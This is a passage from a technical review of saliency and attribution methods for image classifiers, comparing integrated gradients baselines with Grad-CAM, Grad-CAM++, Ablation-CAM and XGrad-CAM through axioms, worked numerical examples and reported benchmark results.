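Proportionality requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the feature's value. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) outputs 1 at (1, 3), so the axiom requires attributions of 1/4 and 3/4. The Shapley value gives 1/2 and 1/2, because neither feature alone activates the unit. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's gradient is never larger than another's, its attribution per unit of change is not larger either. The rule for products divides the output in proportion to the exponents, so for x₁³x₂ at (1, 1), x₁ gets 3/4 and x₂ gets 1/4, while the Shapley value again gives equal shares.

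These theorems are sound, but they don't make integrated gradients the obvious choice. In the first row of the table, only the single-path requirement excludes the Shapley value. In the second row, proportionality excludes it, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and suggest using the more distinctive axioms to decide when integrated gradients is appropriate.

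### The choice of baseline

All these theorems take the baseline as given, but the choice of baseline can change the heatmap completely. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) shows this with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first takes pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' heatmaps should also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

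Shifting a feature can change its integrated gradients attribution if the baseline stays at zero. For f(x) = 2x at x = 1, the attribution is 2. With the shifted feature z = x − 1, the model becomes 2z + 2 and the same input is z = 0. The input now equals the baseline, so its attribution is 0. Both results satisfy completeness.

In the experiment, plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients did give identical heatmaps when the baseline was a black image, defined as the smallest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted along with the digits. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard instead of a constant, the heatmaps differed even with the black baseline, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. With a shift calculated from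 a drawing of a cat, they made a cat appear in the heatmap for a digit.

Affine scale invariance is a partial defence. Adding the checkerboard to both the baseline and the input leaves their difference and the attributions unchanged. The fault therefore lies in fixed rules for choosing a baseline, such as "use zeros", not in the formula. But someone given only the second network cannot know that a checkerboard stands for a blank image. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data can undo the shifts they tested, though not every possible transformation.

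Even without any shift, a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for its classification. It also describes a hypothetical medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, a zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance.

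Each alternative baseline has its own drawback. The valid image farthest from the input avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input and so hardly represents absence. A blurred copy favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines reduces that problem, and expected gradients does this with baselines drawn from a distribution the user has to choose, typically the training data. Lundstrom and colleagues show that a modified form of completeness still holds, in which the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

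Recent measurements suggest that the choice matters a great deal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three path methods on 500 images, using a score called DiffID, for which higher is better:

| Method | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
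| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the image nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients, making it almost equal to that of the spectral method. Much of the apparent advantage of a new path may therefore come from comparing it with integrated gradients on a poor baseline. Sarpong and Commey suggest that a black baseline does badly partly because the line from it begins among inputs unlike the training data, where training did not constrain the gradients.

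Papers use different baselines. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses a black image as the baseline and 50 to 300 steps. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, runs the method with both a zero signal and random noise that matches the mean and variance of the training data, to compare the results. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail".

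*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) presents explicit baselines more favourably, as a possible advantage because they make clear which question is being asked. If the baseline is the average state of a system, for instance, the attributions explain why a prediction differs from the prediction for that state. In a test on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour, all three variables accordingly had little importance near the centre, where predictions differed little from the baseline prediction. But a system may never reach its average state, and the model's output there may then mean very little.

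## Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass per heatmap, whereas integrated gradients computes gradients at dozens or hundreds of points. Both methods average gradients, but Grad-CAM does so over the positions of a feature map rather than along a path from a baseline. This averaging works on almost any convolutional network, but it violates both removal sensitivity and conservation.

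### From gradients to a heatmap

Selvaraju and colleagues compute the heatmap in five steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer.
2. Backpropagate from the class score S to get its gradient at every position of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its Z positions. The mean is the map's weight, wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Fₖ(x, y).
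4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, which gives the map M.
5. Apply a ReLU to M.

S can be any differentiable output, so Selvaraju and colleagues could also apply Grad-CAM to a model that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap highlighted the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". Heatmaps computed from earlier layers of a classifier were progressively worse at locating objects.

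### What the average loses

In the example network, the gradients are (2, −1) for F1 and (0, 2) for F2, so the weights are 0.5 and 1. The map is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2 on the left and 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.5 on the right.

| | Grad-CAM total | Gradient times activation | Removal drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| F2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum | 5.5 | 13 | 12 |

The map adds up to 5.5 and the score is 14, so the conservation error is 8.5/14, or 61%. For the sensitivity error, Fu and colleagues add up the differences between each feature map's total and its removal drop, then divide by the sum of the drops' sizes. Here that gives (4.5 + 2)/12, or 54%.

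Of the 8.5 missing points, 1 is the bias and the other 7.5 come from averaging the gradients. For each feature map, averaging loses Z times the covariance between gradients and activations. F1's activation is largest where its gradient is largest, so the mean gradient understates its contribution.

Multiplying the whole map by 14/5.5 would fix conservation, but the feature maps would then get about 6.4 and 7.6 against score drops of 7 and 5, a sensitivity error of 27%. Rescaling also leaves both the feature maps and the positions in the wrong order. Removing both activations on the left lowers the score by 8, and removing both on the right lowers it by 5, yet Grad-CAM makes the right side brighter.

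Averaging the gradients can also violate Sensitivity(a). Suppose a network has a single feature map F and the score ReLU(F(left) − F(right)). The score is 3 when F is (4, 1) and 0 when F is set to zero. The gradients at (4, 1) are 1 and −1, so their mean is zero and the heatmap is blank.

### When averaging loses nothing

When global average pooling and a linear classifier follow the layer, the gradients of a feature map are the same at every position, so replacing them with their mean changes nothing. Fu and colleagues prove that in this case CAM, Grad-CAM and two later methods, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM, give the same heatmap up to a constant factor.

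Let Aₖ be the mean of feature map k, vₖ its weight in the classifier and b the bias, so that S = Σₖ vₖAₖ + b. Raising one activation by a small amount raises Aₖ by 1/Z of that amount, so the gradient at every position is vₖ/Z. The four methods therefore use these weights:

- CAM uses the classifier weight vₖ itself.
- Grad-CAM uses the mean gradient, which is vₖ/Z.
- Ablation-CAM divides the removal drop by the sum of the map's activations. The drop is vₖAₖ and the sum is ZAₖ, so the result is vₖ/Z.
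- XGrad-CAM averages the gradients with the activations as weights. A weighted average of identical numbers is that same number, vₖ/Z.

The factor Z disappears when the software divides the map by its maximum. Before that step, the last three methods give feature map k a total of vₖAₖ, which equals the drop in the score when that feature map is removed. The whole map sums to S − b, so it satisfies completeness with a zero baseline.

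ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 have this structure, so an experiment on their last convolutional layer cannot rank the four methods. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so the methods can differ there.

The small pooling network from the first section, with classifier weights 1 and 2, has a score of 5.5. Its gradients are 0.5 everywhere in F1 and 1 everywhere in F2, so Grad-CAM gives it the map (2, 3.5), an exact breakdown of the score. The example network gets the same map, although its score is 14. Grad-CAM in effect treats every network as if the feature maps were followed by pooling and a linear classifier.

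### Positions that the network ignores

Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, show that Grad-CAM violates the dummy axiom, or Sensitivity(b). In their example, an image search model compares two pictures by the similarity of their pooled features. They blanked out the left half of one picture's feature maps before the comparison, so nothing there could affect the result. Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the left half, because it applied weights computed from the right half's gradients to the whole picture.

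The same thing can happen in the example network, which ignores F2(left). If that activation rises from 0 to 3, the score stays at 14 and the gradients don't change, so F2 keeps its weight of 1. The left side of the heatmap rises from 2 to 5 and becomes the brighter side.

Grad-CAM satisfies the axiom for whole feature maps, since a map that never affects the score has zero gradients and therefore zero weight. It violates the axiom when the features are positions, and better weights cannot fix this. When F2 has activations (3, 3), removing the map still lowers the score by 5 points, so a weight of 5/6 would satisfy removal sensitivity exactly. But that weight would assign 2.5 points to the left, where F2 has no effect.

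Hamilton and colleagues also compare Grad-CAM with integrated gradients on the feature maps. Integrated gradients reduces to gradient times activation when the baseline is zero and the only step is taken at the input. Grad-CAM matches this only if the gradients are equal at all positions, so they propose a path integral as a repair. They also measure how far attributions deviate from completeness, where 0 is perfect. Grad-CAM scored between 0.46 and 14.9 on four image-search networks.

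### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) developed Grad-CAM++ because Grad-CAM often highlights only part of an object, or misses some objects when a picture contains several of the same class. They illustrate the cause with three feature maps of 80 positions each. The activations and gradients are 1 at 15 positions in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM's weights for the maps are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region is 7.5 times fainter than the largest, although each active position has the same gradient.

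Dividing by the number of active positions instead of 80 gives all three maps a weight of 1. Their totals are then 15, 4 and 2, which equal gradient times activation. In this example, the correction makes the attributions more accurate and the heatmap more complete.

The general method uses

wₖ = Σ αₖ(x, y) × ReLU(∂Y/∂Fₖ(x, y)),

where the ReLU discards negative gradients and α is a separate coefficient for each position. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive α from the second and third derivatives of the output Y. In a ReLU network these derivatives of S are zero wherever they exist, which would make the formula 0/0, so they use Y = exp(S), a smooth function. With g for the gradient of S, the coefficient becomes

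α = g² / (2g² + g³ ΣFₖ) = 1 / (2 + g ΣFₖ) for nonzero g,

where ΣFₖ is the sum of all the activations in the map. Apart from the common factor exp(S), this gives the three maps of the illustration weights of about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5. These are much closer together than Grad-CAM's, but not equal.

For the example network, the weights are 1/6 and 1/4, again without the common factor. The map is about (0.67, 0.92) and adds up to 1.58, which gives a conservation error of 89% and a sensitivity error of 87%. With the factor exp(14) included, the sum is about 1.9 million. The derivation starts by assuming that the map adds up to Y, but it treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating. In this example, the finished map adds up to 58% more than Y. Fu and colleagues also measured errors far above 1 for both axioms on ImageNet.

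The restriction to positive gradients also discards features that lower the score, though these can help to separate classes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use it because they want features that raise the score, as in guided backpropagation. Suppose the pooling network's classifier weights are 1 and −2, so that F2 lowers the class score. Grad-CAM gives (2, −2.5), and the ReLU leaves only the left side. Grad-CAM++ gives F2 a weight of zero, and its heatmap is proportional to F1, or (4, 1), so the right side stays highlighted. Since neither the weights nor the activations after a ReLU can be negative, the final ReLU of Grad-CAM++ has no effect.

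This probably explains a poor result in a test by Fu and colleagues. They took 100 photographs that each contained objects of exactly two classes, made a heatmap for each class and asked five people which class it showed. The share of correct answers was about 71% for Grad-CAM and 31% for Grad-CAM++. (The heatmaps were "guided" versions, multiplied by guided backpropagation to add detail.)

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had tested the restriction differently. They multiplied each image by its heatmap, so that mostly the highlighted parts remained visible, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. On the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, the average drop was 19.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 28.5% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ did worse, at 32.4%, when it included negative gradients. The test favors broad heatmaps, which hide less of the image, but Grad-CAM++ also did at least as well as Grad-CAM when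 the researchers compared regions of equal area. Leaving a second object visible may barely lower the network's confidence, so a method can do well on this test and still confuse people about the class.

The advantage of Grad-CAM++ also depends on the set-up. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, found slightly smaller average drops for Grad-CAM than for Grad-CAM++ on four ResNets, using the layer before pooling and an output that combines the class score with the logarithm of the probability. On ResNet-50 the average drop was 13.8% for Grad-CAM and 14.3% for Grad-CAM++, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found a small difference in favour of Grad-CAM++.

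### What ReLU and rescaling do to the total

With classifier weights 1 and −2, the pooling network has a score of −0.5, which equals the sum of the unprocessed Grad-CAM map (2, −2.5). After the ReLU and division by the maximum, the map becomes (1, 0), which sums to 1. It now shows strong evidence for the class on the left and none against it, even though the class score is negative.

When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU, their localisation error rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. They also show what the ReLU discards by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. In this case that gives (−2, 2.5), and the ReLU then leaves (0, 2.5), the evidence against the class. Cai argues that a ReLU belongs after the sum over feature maps, once positive and negative contributions have cancelled, but that the map before the ReLU is the proper explanation.

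Rescaling removes the size of the score from the picture. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, criticise the original CAM on this account. They consider two common procedures, division by the maximum after a ReLU and min–max rescaling, which sends the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. They find violations of three axioms:

- **Sensitivity.** Both procedures can give zero to a position that affects the output. Min–max rescaling turns the example network's Grad-CAM map of (2, 3.5) into (0, 1), although removing the left side would cost 8 of the 14 points.
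- **Completeness.** Kim and colleagues require the attributions to add up to the class probability. A rescaled map has a maximum of 1, so its total is at least 1, while a softmax probability is always below 1.
- **Implementation invariance.** Adding the same constant to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the heatmap. Adding 10 at each position turns the map (4, 7) into (14, 17). After division by the maximum, the left side rises from 0.57 to 0.82.

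The first two objections apply equally to Grad-CAM as people usually display it, but not to the unprocessed map M, which can be exact in a pooling network. The third objection depends on treating the probability as the output, because the two networks have different scores. This example doesn't affect Grad-CAM, since a constant has no effect on gradients, but adding the same multiple of a feature to every class score would change its heatmap without changing the probabilities.

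Explaining the probability directly would remove such shared terms. Cai shows that, before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM heatmap for the probability of class c is

p_c Σₖ pₖ(E_c − Eₖ),

where k runs over the other classes, pₖ is the probability of class k and Eₖ is the heatmap for its score. Anything common to all the heatmaps cancels. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for the cat's score also highlighted the dog, but the one for its probability did not. The drawback is that the expression shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1. For a picture that ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with near certainty, the probability heatmap failed to highlight the animal.

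Kim and colleagues instead change the classifier. In their method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), the network estimates the probability that the decisive cue is at each location and the probability of each class if it is there. A location's attribution for a class is the product of these two probabilities. For example, the cue might be on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. If a class has probability 0.9 when the cue is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right, its attributions are 0.63 and 0.06, which add up to its predicted probability of 0.69.

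CALM therefore satisfies conservation by construction, but not removal sensitivity. Ruling out the left location would move all the weight to the right, and the prediction would fall from 0.69 to 0.2, a drop of 0.49 instead of 0.63. CALM also requires a new final stage and retraining, so it can't explain an existing classifier. ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.5% to about 70.5%, with slight variation between training procedures.

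CALM's heatmaps were tested on 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three body parts, to see whether the difference between the two species' heatmaps highlighted those parts. CALM's average precision was 34.3% with one training procedure and 27.3% with the other, compared with 29.6% for CAM. Both versions of CALM satisfy conservation, so conservation alone does not explain the first version's improvement over CAM.

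### Grad-CAM as a method for locating objects

A defender of Grad-CAM can reply that its inventors were not trying to divide up the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call it a "class-discriminative localization technique", and most of their tests concern where the evidence for a class lies. To locate an object, they drew a box using the method Zhou and colleagues had used for the original CAM, but set the threshold at 15% of the heatmap's maximum. Multiplying the whole map by a positive number changes its sum but not the box, so conservation does not affect the result.

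Grad-CAM did well by this standard. On VGG-16, its best guess had the wrong class or a badly placed box for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for a method based on plain gradients. The original CAM had an error of 57.2% on its modified network, though its error was slightly lower than Grad-CAM's when the test allowed five guesses. In a pointing test, the brightest position had to fall on the right object, and the method could reject classes absent from the picture. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% on this test, against 60.3% for a rival method.

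Grad-CAM also helped people tell classes apart. When shown a heatmap for one of two objects in a photograph, they named the right object 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

A heatmap can locate an object correctly without showing what the network predicts. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. Grad-CAM still located both animals, which the researchers count as robustness, but the heatmaps did not show that the network now gave both classes a probability near zero.

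The defence is also incomplete, because Selvaraju and colleagues claim in the same paper that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than earlier methods. To support this, they covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded the change in the class score and compared the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM scored highest, but the agreement was weak even though a rank correlation checks only the order of the patches, not the size of each change.

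## Ablation-CAM and the XGrad-CAM reweighting

Grad-CAM uses a feature map's mean gradient as its weight. In the example network, F1 therefore receives 2.5 points in total, although removing it lowers the score by 7. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) proposed a more direct approach in response to criticism of gradient-based heatmaps. It removes each feature map in turn and sets the map's weight according to how far the score falls. Fu and colleagues then derived XGrad-CAM, which gets similar weights from a single backward pass.

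### Ablation-CAM

In the form that Fu and colleagues use, the weight of feature map k is

wₖ = [S(all maps) − S(all maps except k)] / Σ Fₖ(x, y).

Multiplying each feature map by this weight and summing over all positions cancels the denominator, so each map contributes exactly the drop in class score caused by removing it. Ablation-CAM therefore meets removal sensitivity on any network and image.

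In the example network, the drops are 7 and 5 and the activations add up to 5 and 3, so the weights are 7/5 = 1.4 and 5/3 ≈ 1.67. The map is 5.6 on the left and 6.4 on the right. Its total is 12, while the score is 14, so the conservation error is 2/14, or 14.3%. The missing 2 points come from the bias and the interaction inside h2.

Desai and Ramaswamy's formula divides the drop by the size of the feature map, but according to Fu and colleagues, they approximated this size with the class score, so each weight is the fraction of the score that the network loses. In the example, the weights are 7/14 = 0.5 and 5/14 ≈ 0.36, and the two feature maps get 2.5 and 1.07 points. The sensitivity error is 70% and the conservation error is 74%.

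Dividing every weight by the same score doesn't change the final heatmap, since rescaling removes the common factor. But each activation map contributes its drop multiplied by its total activation, so a map with large activations counts for more than its drop justifies. Activation sizes are also partly arbitrary. Doubling a filter's outputs and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's function and all the drops unchanged, but it doubles that map's contribution in the original Ablation-CAM. The same change has no effect on the version with the new denominator.

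The new denominator is also necessary for the proof that Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM coincide on networks with global average pooling. In the small pooling network with classifier weights 1 and 2, the drops are 2.5 and 3, so the original weights have the ratio 1 to 1.2 instead of 1 to 2. In the supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy (2020) expected the two methods to perform almost the same on ResNet-50. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in each heatmap and measured how much confidence the network lost. The average losses were close, at 31.0% for Ablation-CAM and 31.7% for Grad-CAM. But Ablation-CAM lost less on 40.1% of the images and Grad-CAM on 34.8%, whereas identical heatmaps would have tied on every image.

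Ablation-CAM is slow because it needs one forward pass for each feature map, and the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps. Storing that layer's activations and rerunning only the layers after it can save some time. Fu and colleagues measured 0.735 seconds per image for Ablation-CAM, 35 times the 0.021 seconds they measured for Grad-CAM.

The extra time buys some protection against saturation. Suppose a network has a single feature map with activations (8, 6) and the score

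S = 10 − ReLU(10 − F(left) − F(right)).

The activations add up to 14, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the score is 10. Because both gradients are 0, Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap. Removing the feature map lowers the score to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives it all 10 points, about 5.7 on the left and 4.3 on the right.

The protection fails if a second feature map with the same activations feeds the same ReLU. Removing either map then leaves a sum of 14, the score stays at 10, and Ablation-CAM gives both maps zero weight. Any method that removes only one map or input at a time has this problem, as with max(x₁, x₂).

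Desai and Ramaswamy show several Pascal VOC photographs for which VGG-16's class output was saturated. When a photograph contained two kinds of object, Grad-CAM also highlighted the wrong one, while Ablation-CAM kept mostly to the right one. They chose these photographs as illustrations, so it's hard to say how often the difference would matter.

Desai and Ramaswamy also use a photograph of a boxer dog, which VGG-16 identified as a boxer with a probability of 42%. Small changes to the pixels reduced the probability to 0.02%, but the heatmap still located the dog. They count this as robustness, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their cat and dog, but here too the heatmap does not show that the prediction collapsed. Ablation-CAM measures how many points the class score drops when a feature map is removed, but the software then rescales the heatmap, so its values are no longer in points of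 class score.

### Deriving the XGrad-CAM weights

Fu and colleagues wanted weights that meet removal sensitivity and conservation as far as possible, given that no weights can meet both in general. Let dₖ be the removal drop of feature map k and aₖ = wₖ Σ Fₖ(x, y) its total in the heatmap. Their objective adds up the violations of the two axioms:

φ = Σₖ |dₖ − aₖ| + |S − Σₖ aₖ|.

The first part is the sensitivity error and the second the conservation error, both in points of class score. To find good weights without removing anything, they rewrite φ with the identity proved earlier for ReLU networks, which splits the score into gradient times activation and a bias term. The steps are:

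1. Let Gₖ be the sum of gradient times activation over all positions of map k, and ε the bias term. The identity is S = Σⱼ Gⱼ + ε.
2. The same identity holds after the removal of map k. Some ReLUs may have switched on or off, so the remaining maps can have new gradients and the bias term can have a new value. Marking the new quantities with a dash, S(all maps except k) = Σⱼ Gⱼ′ + ε′, where j runs over the other maps.
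3. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the removal drop, dₖ = Gₖ + ζₖ. The leftover ζₖ collects all the indirect effects of the removal: ζₖ = Σⱼ (Gⱼ − Gⱼ′) + (ε − ε′), again with j running over the other maps.
4. With these expressions in place of dₖ and S, the objective becomes φ = Σₖ |Gₖ − aₖ + ζₖ| + |Σₖ (Gₖ − aₖ) + ε|.
5. If ζₖ and ε are small enough to ignore, both parts vanish when aₖ = Gₖ for every map. Dividing Gₖ by the map's total activation gives the weight.

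The resulting formula is

wₖ = Σ [Fₖ(x, y) / ΣFₖ] × ∂S/∂Fₖ(x, y),

where the outer sum runs over positions and ΣFₖ is the total activation of the map. The fractions in square brackets add up to 1, so the weight is a mean of the gradients in which each position counts in proportion to its activation. Grad-CAM takes the plain mean, with the same share for every position.

For F1 in the example network, the activations are (4, 1), so the left has a share of 0.8 and the right 0.2. The gradients are 2 and −1, so the weight is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. F2 has all its activation on the right, so its weight is the gradient there, 2. Grad-CAM's weights for F1 and F2 were 0.5 and 1.

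The reweighting also fixes the blank heatmap that Grad-CAM gives for the score ReLU(F(left) − F(right)) at activations (4, 1). The gradients, 1 and −1, cancel in Grad-CAM's plain mean, but XGrad-CAM's activation-weighted mean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The resulting map, (2.4, 0.6), sums to 3, which equals both the score and the drop in score when the feature map is removed. But XGrad-CAM still depends on the gradients at the current activations, which are zero for the saturated score of 10, so its heatmap there is also blank and the bias term makes up the entire score.

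### When the leftover terms are small

The bias term ε comes from the constants in later layers. The interaction term ζₖ is zero unless removing map k changes what the other maps or the biases contribute. Removing F1 from the example network leaves both hidden units active, so the gradients of F2 don't change, ζ₁ = 0, and the drop of 7 equals G₁. Removing F2 switches h2 off, which changes the gradients of F1 from (2, −1) to (2, 0). The products for F1 then add up to 8 instead of 7, so ζ₂ = 7 − 8 = −1, and the drop is G₂ + ζ₂ = 6 − 1 = 5.

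Both terms should be smaller in deep layers, because fewer biases remain above them and fewer ReLUs that a removal could switch. Fu and colleagues used the same 1,000 images on which they measured the bias term relative to the score to compute a second ratio, the sum of the |ζₖ| divided by the sum of the sizes of the drops. Both ratios were small on average in the last spatial layer (the last one that still has a grid of positions) of AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101.

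Two of these five networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101, were certain to pass because only pooling and a linear classifier follow their last spatial layer. There is no ReLU to switch, so ζₖ is exactly zero, and the bias term is the classifier's constant for that class. The results for AlexNet and the two VGG networks are the informative ones, because these networks have fully connected layers with ReLUs after that layer.

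Even when the interaction terms have a small total, Fu and colleagues point out that ζₖ is large for some feature maps compared with the drop in score from removing the map. These tend to be unimportant maps whose removal barely changes the score, so the absolute error is small and has little effect on the heatmap. The relative error could still matter to someone studying one particular feature map.

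Fu and colleagues found that both terms are rather large in shallow layers, so the derivation no longer justifies the weights there. This limits how much XGrad-CAM can improve the low resolution of class activation maps. An earlier layer with a finer grid would give a finer heatmap, but the approximation gets worse the earlier the layer is.

### The example network

The table compares the three methods on the example network, where the score is 14 and the removal drops are 7 and 5.

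| | Weights | Map (left, right) | Totals for F1 and F2 | Sum | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 and 1 | (2, 3.5) | 2.5 and 3 | 5.5 | 54% | 61% |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.4 and 1.67 | (5.6, 6.4) | 7 and 5 | 12 | 0% | 14.3% |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.4 and 2 | (5.6, 7.4) | 7 and 6 | 13 | 8.3% | 7.1% |

XGrad-CAM gives totals of 7 and 6, the same as gradient times activation and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. This is true in general, because the method sets its weights so that aₖ = Gₖ. XGrad-CAM adds a rule for spreading each total over the positions in proportion to the activations.

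Since the totals are sums of gradient times activation, they differ from the score by exactly the bias term, S − Σ aₖ = ε. XGrad-CAM therefore satisfies conservation exactly in a network without biases. It can also do so by chance in a network with them. If h2 has the bias of −1 considered earlier, the two biases cancel, and the score and the sum of the XGrad-CAM map are both 13. But the removal drops are now 7 and 4, while the map still gives F2 a total of 6. The conservation error has fallen from 7.1% to zero, but the sensitivity error has risen from 8.3% to 18%.

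The two adjusted methods don't correct the positions. The left matters more to the original network, but all three maps are brighter on the right, and the gap between the two sides is larger in XGrad-CAM (1.8 points) than in Grad-CAM (1.5). A single weight per feature map can correct F1's total but can't move its points to the left, where they belong, because the spread of that total depends only on the activations.

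### Ablation-CAM already minimises the objective

In the derivation of XGrad-CAM, the terms ζₖ and ε don't depend on the weights, so they don't prevent φ from being minimised exactly. Setting aₖ = Gₖ + ζₖ, which is the removal drop, makes the sensitivity part zero. Keeping the interaction term ζₖ therefore leads to Ablation-CAM.

Ablation-CAM is in fact always a best possible solution. For any choice of totals,

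|S − Σ dₖ| ≤ |S − Σ aₖ| + |Σ aₖ − Σ dₖ| ≤ |S − Σ aₖ| + Σ |aₖ − dₖ| = φ.

The left-hand side is the gap between the score and the sum of the removal drops. It depends only on the network and the image, so no weights can bring φ below it. Ablation-CAM always reaches this minimum because it has no sensitivity error and its conservation error equals the gap. XGrad-CAM's φ can therefore equal Ablation-CAM's but can't be lower.

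In the example network the minimum is 14 − 12 = 2. Ablation-CAM (φ = 0 + 2) and XGrad-CAM (φ = 1 + 1) both reach it, while Grad-CAM has φ = 6.5 + 8.5 = 15. Many other totals also reach the minimum. The Shapley values of 7.5 and 5.5 give 1 + 1, and totals of 9 and 5, which meet conservation exactly, give 2 + 0. The objective weights the two errors equally, so it doesn't distinguish between these solutions.

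XGrad-CAM is therefore a fast approximation to the optimum. It needs one backward pass, whereas Ablation-CAM needs hundreds of forward passes, and it usually accepts some sensitivity error in exchange for a smaller conservation error. This is a good reason to use it, but it differs from satisfying the axioms "as much as possible", the aim Fu and colleagues state.

### Tests on VGG-16

Fu and colleagues compared four methods on the last spatial layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They measured the errors and the confidence drop on the ImageNet validation images for the class the network ranked first.

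| | Sensitivity error | Conservation error | Confidence drop | Correct class named | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.469 | about 0.709 | 0.021 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 | 0.484 | about 0.700 | 0.735 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.491 | about 0.702 | 0.021 |
| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 0.494 | about 0.308 | 0.022 |

XGrad-CAM reduces Grad-CAM's sensitivity error by almost three quarters and its conservation error by more than four fifths, without taking longer. Ablation-CAM has no sensitivity error by design, but its conservation error is nearly three times that of XGrad-CAM. Adding the two error columns wouldn't give a valid overall ranking, because sensitivity error is relative to the removal drops and conservation error is relative to the score.

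The XGrad-CAM row largely repeats an earlier measurement. Its conservation error is |ε| divided by the score, and its sensitivity error is the sum of the |ζₖ| divided by the sum of the drops. Fu and colleagues had already measured both ratios on 1,000 images to justify dropping ε and ζₖ. The figures of 0.051 and 0.085 confirm that these terms are small in this layer of VGG-16, but the earlier measurement made a different result very unlikely.

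Grad-CAM's errors of 0.313 and 0.303 are harder to interpret because they are close to what a map would have if it were correct except that every weight was 30% too small. Such a map would have a sensitivity error of 0.3, and a conservation error of about 0.3 if the drops roughly add up to the score. Yet after rescaling, it would look exactly like the correct map. The errors therefore don't show how far Grad-CAM gets the relative importance of the feature maps wrong.

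The same problem is worse for Grad-CAM++. In a pooling network, a feature map with a positive weight that should get t points gets Z·t/(2 + t) from Grad-CAM++, where Z is the number of positions, even without the exponential factor discussed earlier. On a 7 by 7 grid, a map that should get 1 point gets about 16, and a map that should get 0.1 gets about 2.3, which is 23 times too much. Errors far above 1 are therefore expected, but much of the excess is a factor common to all the maps, which does not affect the displayed heatmap.

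The **confidence drop** test measures whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's prediction. Fu and colleagues took the top 20% of each heatmap and blended those pixels with a constant colour in proportion to the heatmap's value, so a pixel with the value 1 was fully replaced and one with the value 0.5 was half replaced. They then recorded the relative fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger fall is better. A score of 0.491 means that the probability fell by 49.1% on average.

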